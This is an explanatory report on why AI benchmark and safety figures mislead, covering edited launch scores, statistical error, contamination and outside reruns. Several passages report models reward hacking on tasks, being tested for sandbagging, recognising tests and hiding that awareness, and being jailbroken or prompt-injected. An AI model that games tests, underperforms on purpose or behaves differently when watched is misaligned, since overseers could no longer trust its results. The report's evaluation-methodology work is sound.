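OpenAI first published the launch post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon. The company would not explain why, but said the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found that several figures had changed between the two versions. Most had changed back by 5 September.

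| Figure | First version, 3 September | Republished version, 3 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent ExploitBench tasks | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

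Fable 5.1's mathematics score was also 83% for part of 4 September. Some edits helped Anthropic by raising its HealthBench Professional scores, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Opus 5.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. That is a reasonable explanation for many of the changes, but Astra's hallucination rate fell by only 2.2 points, and that halved it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that the system card gives barely any details about this test, not even the number of questions. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the 2% rate came from a lucky run or a different method.

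The ARC-AGI-3 score had also changed before launch. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed 98.6%. The change probably came from the choice of effort setting. In ARC Prize's table, Astra scored 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states in the post that it reports the highest score from any effort setting. Any developer can get a small boost like this by running a test at several settings and publishing the best result.

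OpenAI has given two explanations for the ExploitBench change. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol, which would make that score too high. In a footnote to the post, OpenAI attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns that real customers would not face, which would make that score too low. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by last-minute changes, but he wants companies to report what they changed when they revise a score. Without such a report, readers had to work out this change from archived copies.

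### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

A developer can calculate a percentage correctly and still mislead readers if some of the successes or failures counted in it aren't real.

Reward hacking has a particularly large effect on time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group first works out how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The headline figure is usually the length at which that chance is 50%, and changing a few verdicts on the longest tasks can move it a long way. Excluding reward hacking roughly halved the GPT-5.4 estimate mentioned earlier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task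 Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The lower one may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

If refusals are marked wrong, a model loses points even on questions it could have answered correctly, so its score can understate its ability. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science benchmarks in its launch post because they refused most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, it substituted answers from Opus 5 when Fable 5.1 refused, so the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 is partly a score for Opus 5. On ExploitGym, the scores listed under Fable come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI discloses these choices in footnotes, and each is defensible, but anyone who copies the numbers without the footnotes will attribute them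 to the wrong system.

Contamination raises scores, and it is hard to estimate by how much. OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the company was concerned that exposure to old software flaws might have helped it. OpenAI therefore built an internal version from 20 flaws dating from June to August 2026, and Astra scored 39%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new tasks may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible under the test's rules. Even so, 39% is a better guide than 100% to how Astra would do on flaws it has never seen.

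Broken tasks can push a score either way. Missing files or unreliable tools can make a task impossible. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI could run only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower a score of 70% to about 67%. The test environment can also reveal the answers. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench by looking up the later fixes in each project's full history, which somebody had apparently left in the test environment.

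Lenient scorers inflate success rates. McFadyen and colleagues counted the best of many submissions, a lenient rule that they disclosed. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. An automatic grader may be unintentionally lenient, so the international network recommends checking a sample of its verdicts against human judgements. In a safety test, however, a lenient grader that overlooks harmful answers makes the reported rate of harm too low.

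### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that recognizes it is being tested can look safer than it is. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving it reason to believe that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn the skills being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third.

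Apollo then read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to underperform, and in 0% of the comparison samples. The scores were accurate, and there was little sign of sandbagging. But a model that suspects an honesty test has a reason to answer honestly, so the result is weaker evidence of what it would do if it suspected nothing.

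There is some evidence that awareness of being tested directly changes models' behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers reduced this awareness and fell when they increased it. Anthropic warns that such awareness in its own alignment tests can lead testers to overestimate safety, and it has tried to make the test conversations more realistic.

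How often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it notices. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 (evidently not the same measurement as the 52%). The lower rate may not mean that Sol noticed less often. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a lower rate of bad behaviour is reassuring only if the developer also shows that the model didn't recognise the test.

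### Which way each error points

The quality of the attack is another source of error in tests of safeguards. AISI's experts found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every kind of malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to apply it consistently over long exchanges. OpenAI concludes that a test with simpler prompts would support only a claim about resistance to simple prompts. It adds that an attack with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger. The number of attempts also affects the result, as it did in Anthropic's browser test.

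In the table below, an error "flatters" a claim if it makes the claim look better supported than it is, so the same error may flatter one claim but not another.

| Error | Effect on the figure | Claim it flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation: a poor harness or small budget | Lowers task scores | "The model cannot do this" |
| Strong elicitation: the best harness, effort level or run | Raises task scores above what users normally get | "The model performs this well" |
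| Different harnesses for different models | Favours the model with the better harness | "This model beats that one" |
| Reward hacking counted as success | Raises task scores | "The model performs this well" |
| Refusals counted as failures | Lowers task scores | "The model cannot do this" |
| Contamination | Raises task scores | "The model performs this well" |
| Broken tasks | Lowers scores if tasks are impossible; raises them if answers are exposed | Either of the two claims about ability |
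| Lenient scorer | Raises task scores; lowers the reported rate of harm | "The model performs this well" or "The model behaves well" |
| Weak attack | Lowers the attack success rate | "The safeguards hold" |
| Recognisable test | Lowers the rate of misbehaviour; lowers task scores if the model sandbags | "The model behaves well" or "The model cannot do this" |

Whether a test should use strong elicitation depends on the claim it supports. A prospective buyer of Astra needs to know how it performs in an ordinary set-up, where it may fall short of a score obtained with the best possible harness. Somebody deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs results from the best possible harness, because a determined attacker may build one. OpenAI rightly recommends the strongest credible set-up for claims about ability and a shared set-up for comparisons. But in its ARC-AGI-3 table, it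 used the strongest set-up for Astra and presented the result as if it came from a shared one.

An internal harness can lower a score as well as inflate it. Developers know their own models well and may get more out of them than outsiders can. This tends to raise performance scores, but it also makes a finding that a model lacks a dangerous skill more convincing. A developer in a hurry may instead use a weak harness, and nobody outside would know. Outsiders' harnesses have biases too. AISI, for example, acknowledged that its limit of 2.5 million tokens could cause its tests to understate what models can do.

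One error in an internal test can mislead readers in two ways. OpenAI built and ran the test of recent ExploitBench tasks, and says the turn limit made GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 5.5% too low. The low score made Sol look less dangerous than it was. It also made Astra's improvement over Sol look larger, because Astra's 39% is about seven times 5.5% but only about three and a half times 11.5%.

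## Telling a real difference from chance

Changing the harness can move a score by tens of points, but a gap between two scores may also be due to chance. The same model rarely gets exactly the same score twice, even with identical software and questions. To judge whether a developer's score and an outsider's agree or conflict, a reader needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The standard error of a score

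Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool that the tester could have used. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of the miss. For questions marked right or wrong,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. A model that scores 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/198), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so here it runs from about 80% to 90%. Halving its width would take four times as many questions.

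Error bars in developers' charts often show one standard error instead of a 95% confidence interval. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, points out that such a bar has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, and advises readers to roughly double it. He also found many charts with no indication of which kind of bar they show.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for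 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### The standard error of a difference

If two scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). When the two standard errors are equal, the gap must exceed about 2.8 times either score's standard error, not 1.96 times, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

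Whether a gap could be chance can therefore depend on whether the ± is one standard error or a 95% interval. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses as 94.67% ± 0.73%, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5. Suppose both models were tested on the same number of prompts. If the ± is one standard error, the gap is about 1.8 times its standard error and could be chance. If the ± is a 95% interval, the gap is about 3.4 times its standard error, and chance is a poor explanation.

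That calculation doesn't account for the fact that both models probably answered the same prompts. If they did, an unusually hard set of prompts lowers both scores, so it explains little of the gap between them. A paired comparison accounts for this by measuring the difference between the models on each prompt.

Suppose model A answers 172 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 160, for scores of 86% and 80%. Treated as separate samples, the 6-point gap has a standard error of 3.7 points and could easily be chance. But suppose their results differ on only 20 questions, with A alone right on 16 and B alone right on 4. The paired standard error is then 2.2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If their results differ on 60 questions, split 36 to 24, the paired standard error is 3.9 points and the gap could again easily be chance. The overall scores are the same in both cases,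 so readers need the question-by-question results to tell them apart.

Pairing matters even more when a developer and an outsider test the same model on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from the choice of questions from the noise in the model's answers, which vary from one attempt to the next. Both parties used the same questions, so only the answer noise can make their scores differ by chance. Each party can shrink it by averaging several runs. Wang, a researcher at Meta, estimates how large a gap between two typical models must be on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, to pass the 5% standard:

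| Comparison | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run each | 11 |
| Paired, one run each | 8 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 2–4 |

A test needs to be even larger to detect a real difference reliably. In an example by Miller, a test with 198 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13.2 points when each model answers every question once, or 7.5 points when each answers every question ten times. Detecting a 3-point difference with the same reliability would take about 1,000 questions, even under favourable assumptions.

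Developers rarely publish results for each question. When they don't, Wang's rule of thumb is that the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one score. Wang based this rule on more than 100,000 pairs of models. By this rule, if two models score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of less than about 5 points is inconclusive. The rule comes from tests that score whether answers are correct, so it may not hold for safety tests.

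### When nothing went wrong

When a tester finds no failures, p = 0 and the standard-error formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the tester has proved the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, argues that methods like this usually understate uncertainty badly when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

If a model has no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A model that fails at rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without failing, and setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the limit. With 300 trials and no failures, the limit is about 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of that result (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

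Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call a technique safe because no patient has yet been harmed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits the rule to samples above 30 and also asks how thorough the search for harm was, a question that applies equally to AI tests. If an automatic grader catches only half of the harmful answers, the upper limit doubles.

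Multiplying the limit by the number of requests shows how many failures a clean test still allows.

| Independent trials with no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Expected failures in a million requests, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the real number may be far lower. They also apply only if the million requests resemble the test prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to project failures in deployment and calls it a first approximation that leaves out attackers who adapt.

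Similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In Anthropic's browser test, Mythos 5 with the updated safeguards had an attack success rate of 0%, from up to ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.23%. If the attempts within a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only 129 trials and the limit is 2.3%. The right limit is probably somewhere between, but the lower one is not safe to quote. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses the more cautious count in an experiment that produced no false alarms. It bases its verdict on 20 components, with a limit of 13.9%, and reports a finer count of 54, with a limit of 5.4%, only as description.

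A test with no failures is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026) calculates the difference for a set of 520 prompts in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Passing all 520 favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by nearly 14 to 1. It favours a rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

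Adding prompts is a slow way to fix this, and Kaur argues for tests that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. In an illustrative case, an attack campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. A campaign that broke 90% of both would not help the tester distinguish them, despite its high success rate.

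### Repeated attempts

Even a small failure rate per attempt gives an attacker a large chance of success if they can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100.

The formula requires every attempt to have the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and this is often false. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model. 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures, while several prompts produced failures all three times. If one prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but repeating a randomly chosen prompt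 100 times has only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, not the 63% the formula gives.

In Anthropic's browser evaluation, 6.5% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded with the deployed safeguards in place. If attempts were independent, ten attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in about 49% of scenarios. The actual figure was 19%, evidently because the successes clustered in a few vulnerable scenarios. Calculating the per-scenario risk from the 6.5% and assuming independence would therefore have overstated it by a factor of about two and a half.

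The formula can also understate the risk. An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and one who finds a prompt that always works can reuse it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate a separate probability for each query instead of relying on the average. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast bad behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

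### The best of several runs

Chance also inflates the result when a developer runs a test several times and publishes the highest score. If scores from repeated runs follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.5. This standard deviation measures only the variation between runs, since the questions stay the same. If it is 2 points, which is plausible for GPQA Diamond, publishing the best of five adds about 2.3 points on average and the best of ten about 3.1, with no change in the model.

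Averaging the runs removes the bias that comes from reporting only the best one, and gives a more precise score. Publishing the best of several effort settings, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, can inflate the score in the same way, although some of the gain may be real.

Leaderboards pose a similar problem because the model in first place was probably lucky as well as good. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% at extra-high effort, followed by the same model at max effort with 96.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. The gap between first and third place is one point, or two questions, while the standard error at this level is about 1.4 points. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed another public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

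### Epoch AI's check on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI used this kind of arithmetic to test whether developers inflate their scores. It took the best-performing model from each of eight developers for which it had its own GPQA Diamond result and compared the published score with its own. The models date from 2023 to 2025. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed.

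| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Gap (points) | Epoch's SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
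| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each gap between a developer's score and its own by the gap's standard error, then checked whether the result exceeded 1.96. None exceeded 1.0. Epoch concluded that most developers' scores align closely with its own and that systematic overestimation seems rare.

That is good evidence against gross inflation on this test, but it doesn't rule out small inflation. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, only gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more would have been flagged. The comparison was also unpaired. Epoch usually averages 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, which should cut the noise from variation in the model's answers to well under 1 point in GPT-5's score, so most of the 2.2-point standard error must come from the choice of questions. Developers using the same 198 questions share that noise, so a paired analysis could have detected smaller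 discrepancies. It would also have had to account for noise in the developers' own runs, which Epoch's method leaves out.

Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's, and the average excess is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.1. Publishing the better of two runs would give a developer about that much, but so could a slightly better prompt. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found a much larger gap, with self-reported scores 5.0 points higher on average across 194 matched pairs and an interval of 3.5 to 6.6. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but the figure pools several data sources, and differences in set-up could account for some or all of it.

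In an older case, a developer's result and an outside result differed by more than chance would explain. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got 55% ± 3. If the 3 is one standard error, as on Epoch's charts, the gap is more than three standard errors. Reporting only the best of ten runs would explain less than half of it. Epoch attributed the gap to different evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are).

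### Why a fixed threshold misleads

A fixed threshold, such as calling any gap above 5 points a disagreement, can't replace the arithmetic because it ignores sampling variance. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, use such a threshold in a system that collects results from many sources, flagging scores that differ by more than 5% of the measure's range. They acknowledge this limitation.

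The table shows how the threshold would perform if two parties each ran the same model once on the same questions. It assumes that the average score is 50% and that the model's chance of success on each question is spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Questions | Chance of a gap above 5 points by luck | Gap needed to pass the 5% standard (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 54% | 16 |
| 200 | About 20% | 8 |
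| 500 | About 5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | 3.6 |
| 5,000 | Practically zero | 1.6 |

On a 50-question test, the threshold would flag more than half of all honest reruns. On a 5,000-question test, it would not flag a 3-point discrepancy, even though chance would almost never produce one that large. Under these assumptions, the threshold is suitable mainly for tests of about 500 questions.

Failure rates in safety tests are often low, so a tenfold increase, such as from 0.5% to 5%, can stay under the threshold. In a small test, a gap can exceed the threshold and still be due to chance. In *PresenceBench* (2026), models failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 of 72 under another. That gap of 6.9 percentage points exceeds the threshold, but its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +15.7. Because the interval includes both no difference and a rise of 15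 points, the result doesn't establish whether the first set of instructions made the models less safe.

### An order of checks

A reader with two figures that differ should first check whether chance could explain the gap, because this check requires only the scores and the number of questions. If the gap is less than about two standard errors of the difference, the reader can say only that the figures don't clearly conflict. The reader can say that they agree only if every value in the confidence interval for the gap is too small to matter for the decision at hand. At the 5% significance level, comparing 20 pairs of figures with no real differences will produce about one false alarm on average, so a single conflict picked out of a long table needs stronger evidence.

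If chance is an unlikely explanation, the next one to consider is a difference in set-up. The record of each figure should show whether the model version, safeguards, harness, budget and scoring rule were the same. For example, a difference in harness accounts for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. If the developer did not report the relevant details, the conflict stays unexplained, as in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet case.

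If the gap persists when the set-ups match, the developer's figure is contested. The reader should give both figures and say who measured each. Calling the developer's figure false would go too far, because the outsider may have made the mistake.

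## What outsiders found when they ran the tests

A developer's figure usually can't be compared with an outsider's because only one of the two has been published. Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026. For 98.2% of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

### How often two parties report the same test

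The one party reporting a result is often an outsider, so 98.2% is not the share of developers' claims that nobody has checked. On MMLU-Pro, a popular public test of knowledge and reasoning, the collection has results for 401 models. Only outsiders had reported scores for 383, only developers for 6, and both for 12. So 12 of the 18 models with a developer's score also had an outside score. Across the whole collection, however, only 180 pairings, about 0.4%, had reports from both.

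When several organisations did score the same model on the same benchmark, they often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which different organisations had also used the same metric. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. Reuel and colleagues also report a flagged disagreement in only 7.2% of all multi-party pairings. That figure is much lower because it counts all of the roughly 900 pairings with more than one reporter, and apparently most of those had no metric in common, so nobody could compare the scores. The 51.9% is the better guide to how often comparable scores differ, although it rests on a small sample.

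Some of the disagreements are far too large to be chance. LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 84.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while Artificial Analysis lists it at 98.9%. Other apparent disagreements may come from comparing different models or benchmarks. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, the collection has 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, an evaluation group. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and a small one and a large one could easily differ by 41 points. The software that matches names was right for 98.3% of a sample of models but only 77.4% of a sample of benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues warn that it could create false disagreements by treating two benchmarks as one, or hide real overlap by splitting one benchmark in two.

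The scores in the collection also come with little of the information needed to rerun the tests. For the 180 pairings reported by both outsiders and developers, outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic fields needed, and developers' records contained 0.0%. An ordinary question set requires only two such fields, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. Tests of agents require three more, including the harness.

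The 0.0% describes what reached the database, which may be less than developers disclosed. The run data come from a repository that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues built from many sources (*Every Eval Ever*, 2026). Its converters read settings directly from the logs of three widely used testing programs, and outsiders are probably more likely than developers to share such logs. A volunteer who copies a developer's score from a long PDF may omit the footnotes. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform using the same sources. That is plausible, given how many gaps a careful reader finds in a system card, but the 0.0% doesn't prove that developers disclose nothing.

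### Why safety looks better checked than it is

Developers were the only reporters for just 0.8% of pairings on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agentic benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones. This seems reassuring, but it does not necessarily mean that outsiders check almost every safety claim.

The more likely explanation is what the collection contains. Its results come from the converters, copies of public leaderboards and volunteers' contributions, all of which favour named benchmarks that outsiders can run. Anthropic's harmless-response test and browser test have no public version that could be used on a leaderboard. The repository accepts results from documents as well as logs, so a volunteer could copy the scores from a system card by hand, but nothing in the process collects such tests systematically. Reuel and colleagues say that their corpus is incomplete and that the missing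 results probably differ from the ones they have.

The "safety" label is also narrow. Reuel and colleagues had a language model sort the benchmarks by name alone, then checked its choices and corrected some. They reserved the label for tests of harm avoidance, toxicity or resistance to attack, and put alignment benchmarks under other headings. So the 0.8% means that outsiders have usually run the public benchmarks whose subject is "safety". It gives almost no information about the private tests behind most safety figures in system cards.

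### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known conflict between a developer's score and an outsider's concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3, then its most powerful reasoning model, and announced that it could solve more than 25% of the problems. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said other models solved less than 2%. On 18 April 2025, two days after o3's public release, Epoch AI published its own result for the model, about 10%.

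The 15-point gap is too large to be chance. Even if each score came from only 100 problems, the gap would be almost three standard errors of the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the set-up, the model and the problems, all of which had changed.

OpenAI had given the model more computing power in December. According to BusinessGhana, Chen said in the livestream that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which meant the model could do far more reasoning on each problem. The December model was also a pre-release version, as Crouse (2025) notes in *OpenAI's o3*. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, who worked at OpenAI, told viewers the company had since optimised o3 for cost and general usefulness. Finally, Epoch AI had updated FrontierMath in the meantime, changing the number of problems.

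Another, more suspicious explanation was that OpenAI, which had paid for FrontierMath, could have seen the problems and trained on them or tuned its harness to them. Fortune (2025) was already describing a "benchmarking scandal" in January. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark, and admitted that it had not been clear enough about its relationship with OpenAI.

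The evidence fits the innocent explanations better. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, and BusinessGhana reports that it matched what Epoch AI found. If o3 scored about 10% with modest computing power and over 25% with a lot, the difference in computing power alone could explain the gap. Training on the problems should have raised the lower score as well. AISI later found that a tenfold larger token budget added about 12 points on a small FrontierMath sample, which also supports the computing-power explanation. The change of model probably contributed too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation tested o3 on its own puzzles and found the released version significantly weaker than the December preview. Nobody outside OpenAI could separate the two causes without being able to run the December model.

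So the 25% was probably a real measurement, but of something customers couldn't buy. OpenAI mentioned the high-compute setting, though most people who repeated the figure did not. The comparison with other models was more misleading, because it set o3's best result under generous conditions beside the scores of rivals' public products under ordinary ones. OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 nearly two years later.

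Both scores have since lost most of their value. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. If some of the answer keys used in 2024 and 2025 were wrong, both parties will have marked some correct answers as failures. Matching scores would not have exposed this because both parties used the same faulty problems, so a reproduction can confirm that a developer ran a test correctly without showing that the test itself was sound.

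### Reruns of open models

Outsiders who test open models often get results that don't match the developer's, even though these models should be the easiest to check. Anyone can download the weights and run a public test without the developer's permission.

OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores at three levels of reasoning effort. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the smaller model scored between 80.4% and 85.3% and the larger one between 85.9% and 90.0%. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) tested both models with its own general-purpose prompts and got 69% and 64%. The higher of these scores is 11 points below the lowest in OpenAI's table.

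In this case the outside test deserves more suspicion than the developer's. The larger model did no better than the smaller one on nearly half of the benchmarks. A problem with the prompts or settings is at least as likely to explain this as a surprising fact about the models, which is how *Is GPT-OSS Good?* treats it. The same prompts set off a security feature that stopped another model in the study, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from answering, so it scored poorly. A reader who saw only the two sets of MMLU scores might have accused OpenAI of inflating its results by up to 26 points.

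Scores for open models can also vary widely with the effort setting and the harness. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b scored 37.4% on SWE-bench Verified at low effort and 60.7% at high effort. Published MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, include 63.7% and 48.8%, and Batzner and colleagues attribute the difference to the harness.

Batzner and colleagues also reran a set of tests themselves and compared the results question by question. They took three models and fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a public testing project at Stanford, and checked their own scores against HELM's official records. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores agreed, and randomness in the models' answers could account for the rest. Two other benchmarks went wrong in more instructive ways:

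- On one, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official run and the rerun had used different examples. Both had followed the same recipe, but an update to the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.
- On a reasoning test, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers, which had all scored zero. In the rerun the model gave real answers and got some of them right.

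On the reasoning test, the published score was the faulty one, even though HELM is careful and isn't a developer. Batzner and colleagues could find the fault only because HELM publishes the model's answer to every question. With only the two percentages, they would have seen a disagreement but couldn't have told which score was wrong. Even with full records, they couldn't explain every mismatch, because details of how a host had run the model were often missing. Across their repository, 98% of entries omit which service or platform ran the model.

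### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Outsiders can seldom rerun a developer's private safety tests. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's released models instead. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each used the other's API, with some external safeguards relaxed so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. The companies published their findings on 27 August.

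OpenAI reported that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests of factual errors. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most of its simulated scenarios, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with harmful requests.

Each company used its own prompts and grader to look for the same kinds of misbehaviour that the other had tested for. In places this turned up more misbehaviour than a reader of the developer's own system card might have expected. The exercise was closer to replication than to reproduction, since neither company was trying to reproduce a figure from the other's card. Because their tests differed, the results can't be used to check whether any published percentage was right.

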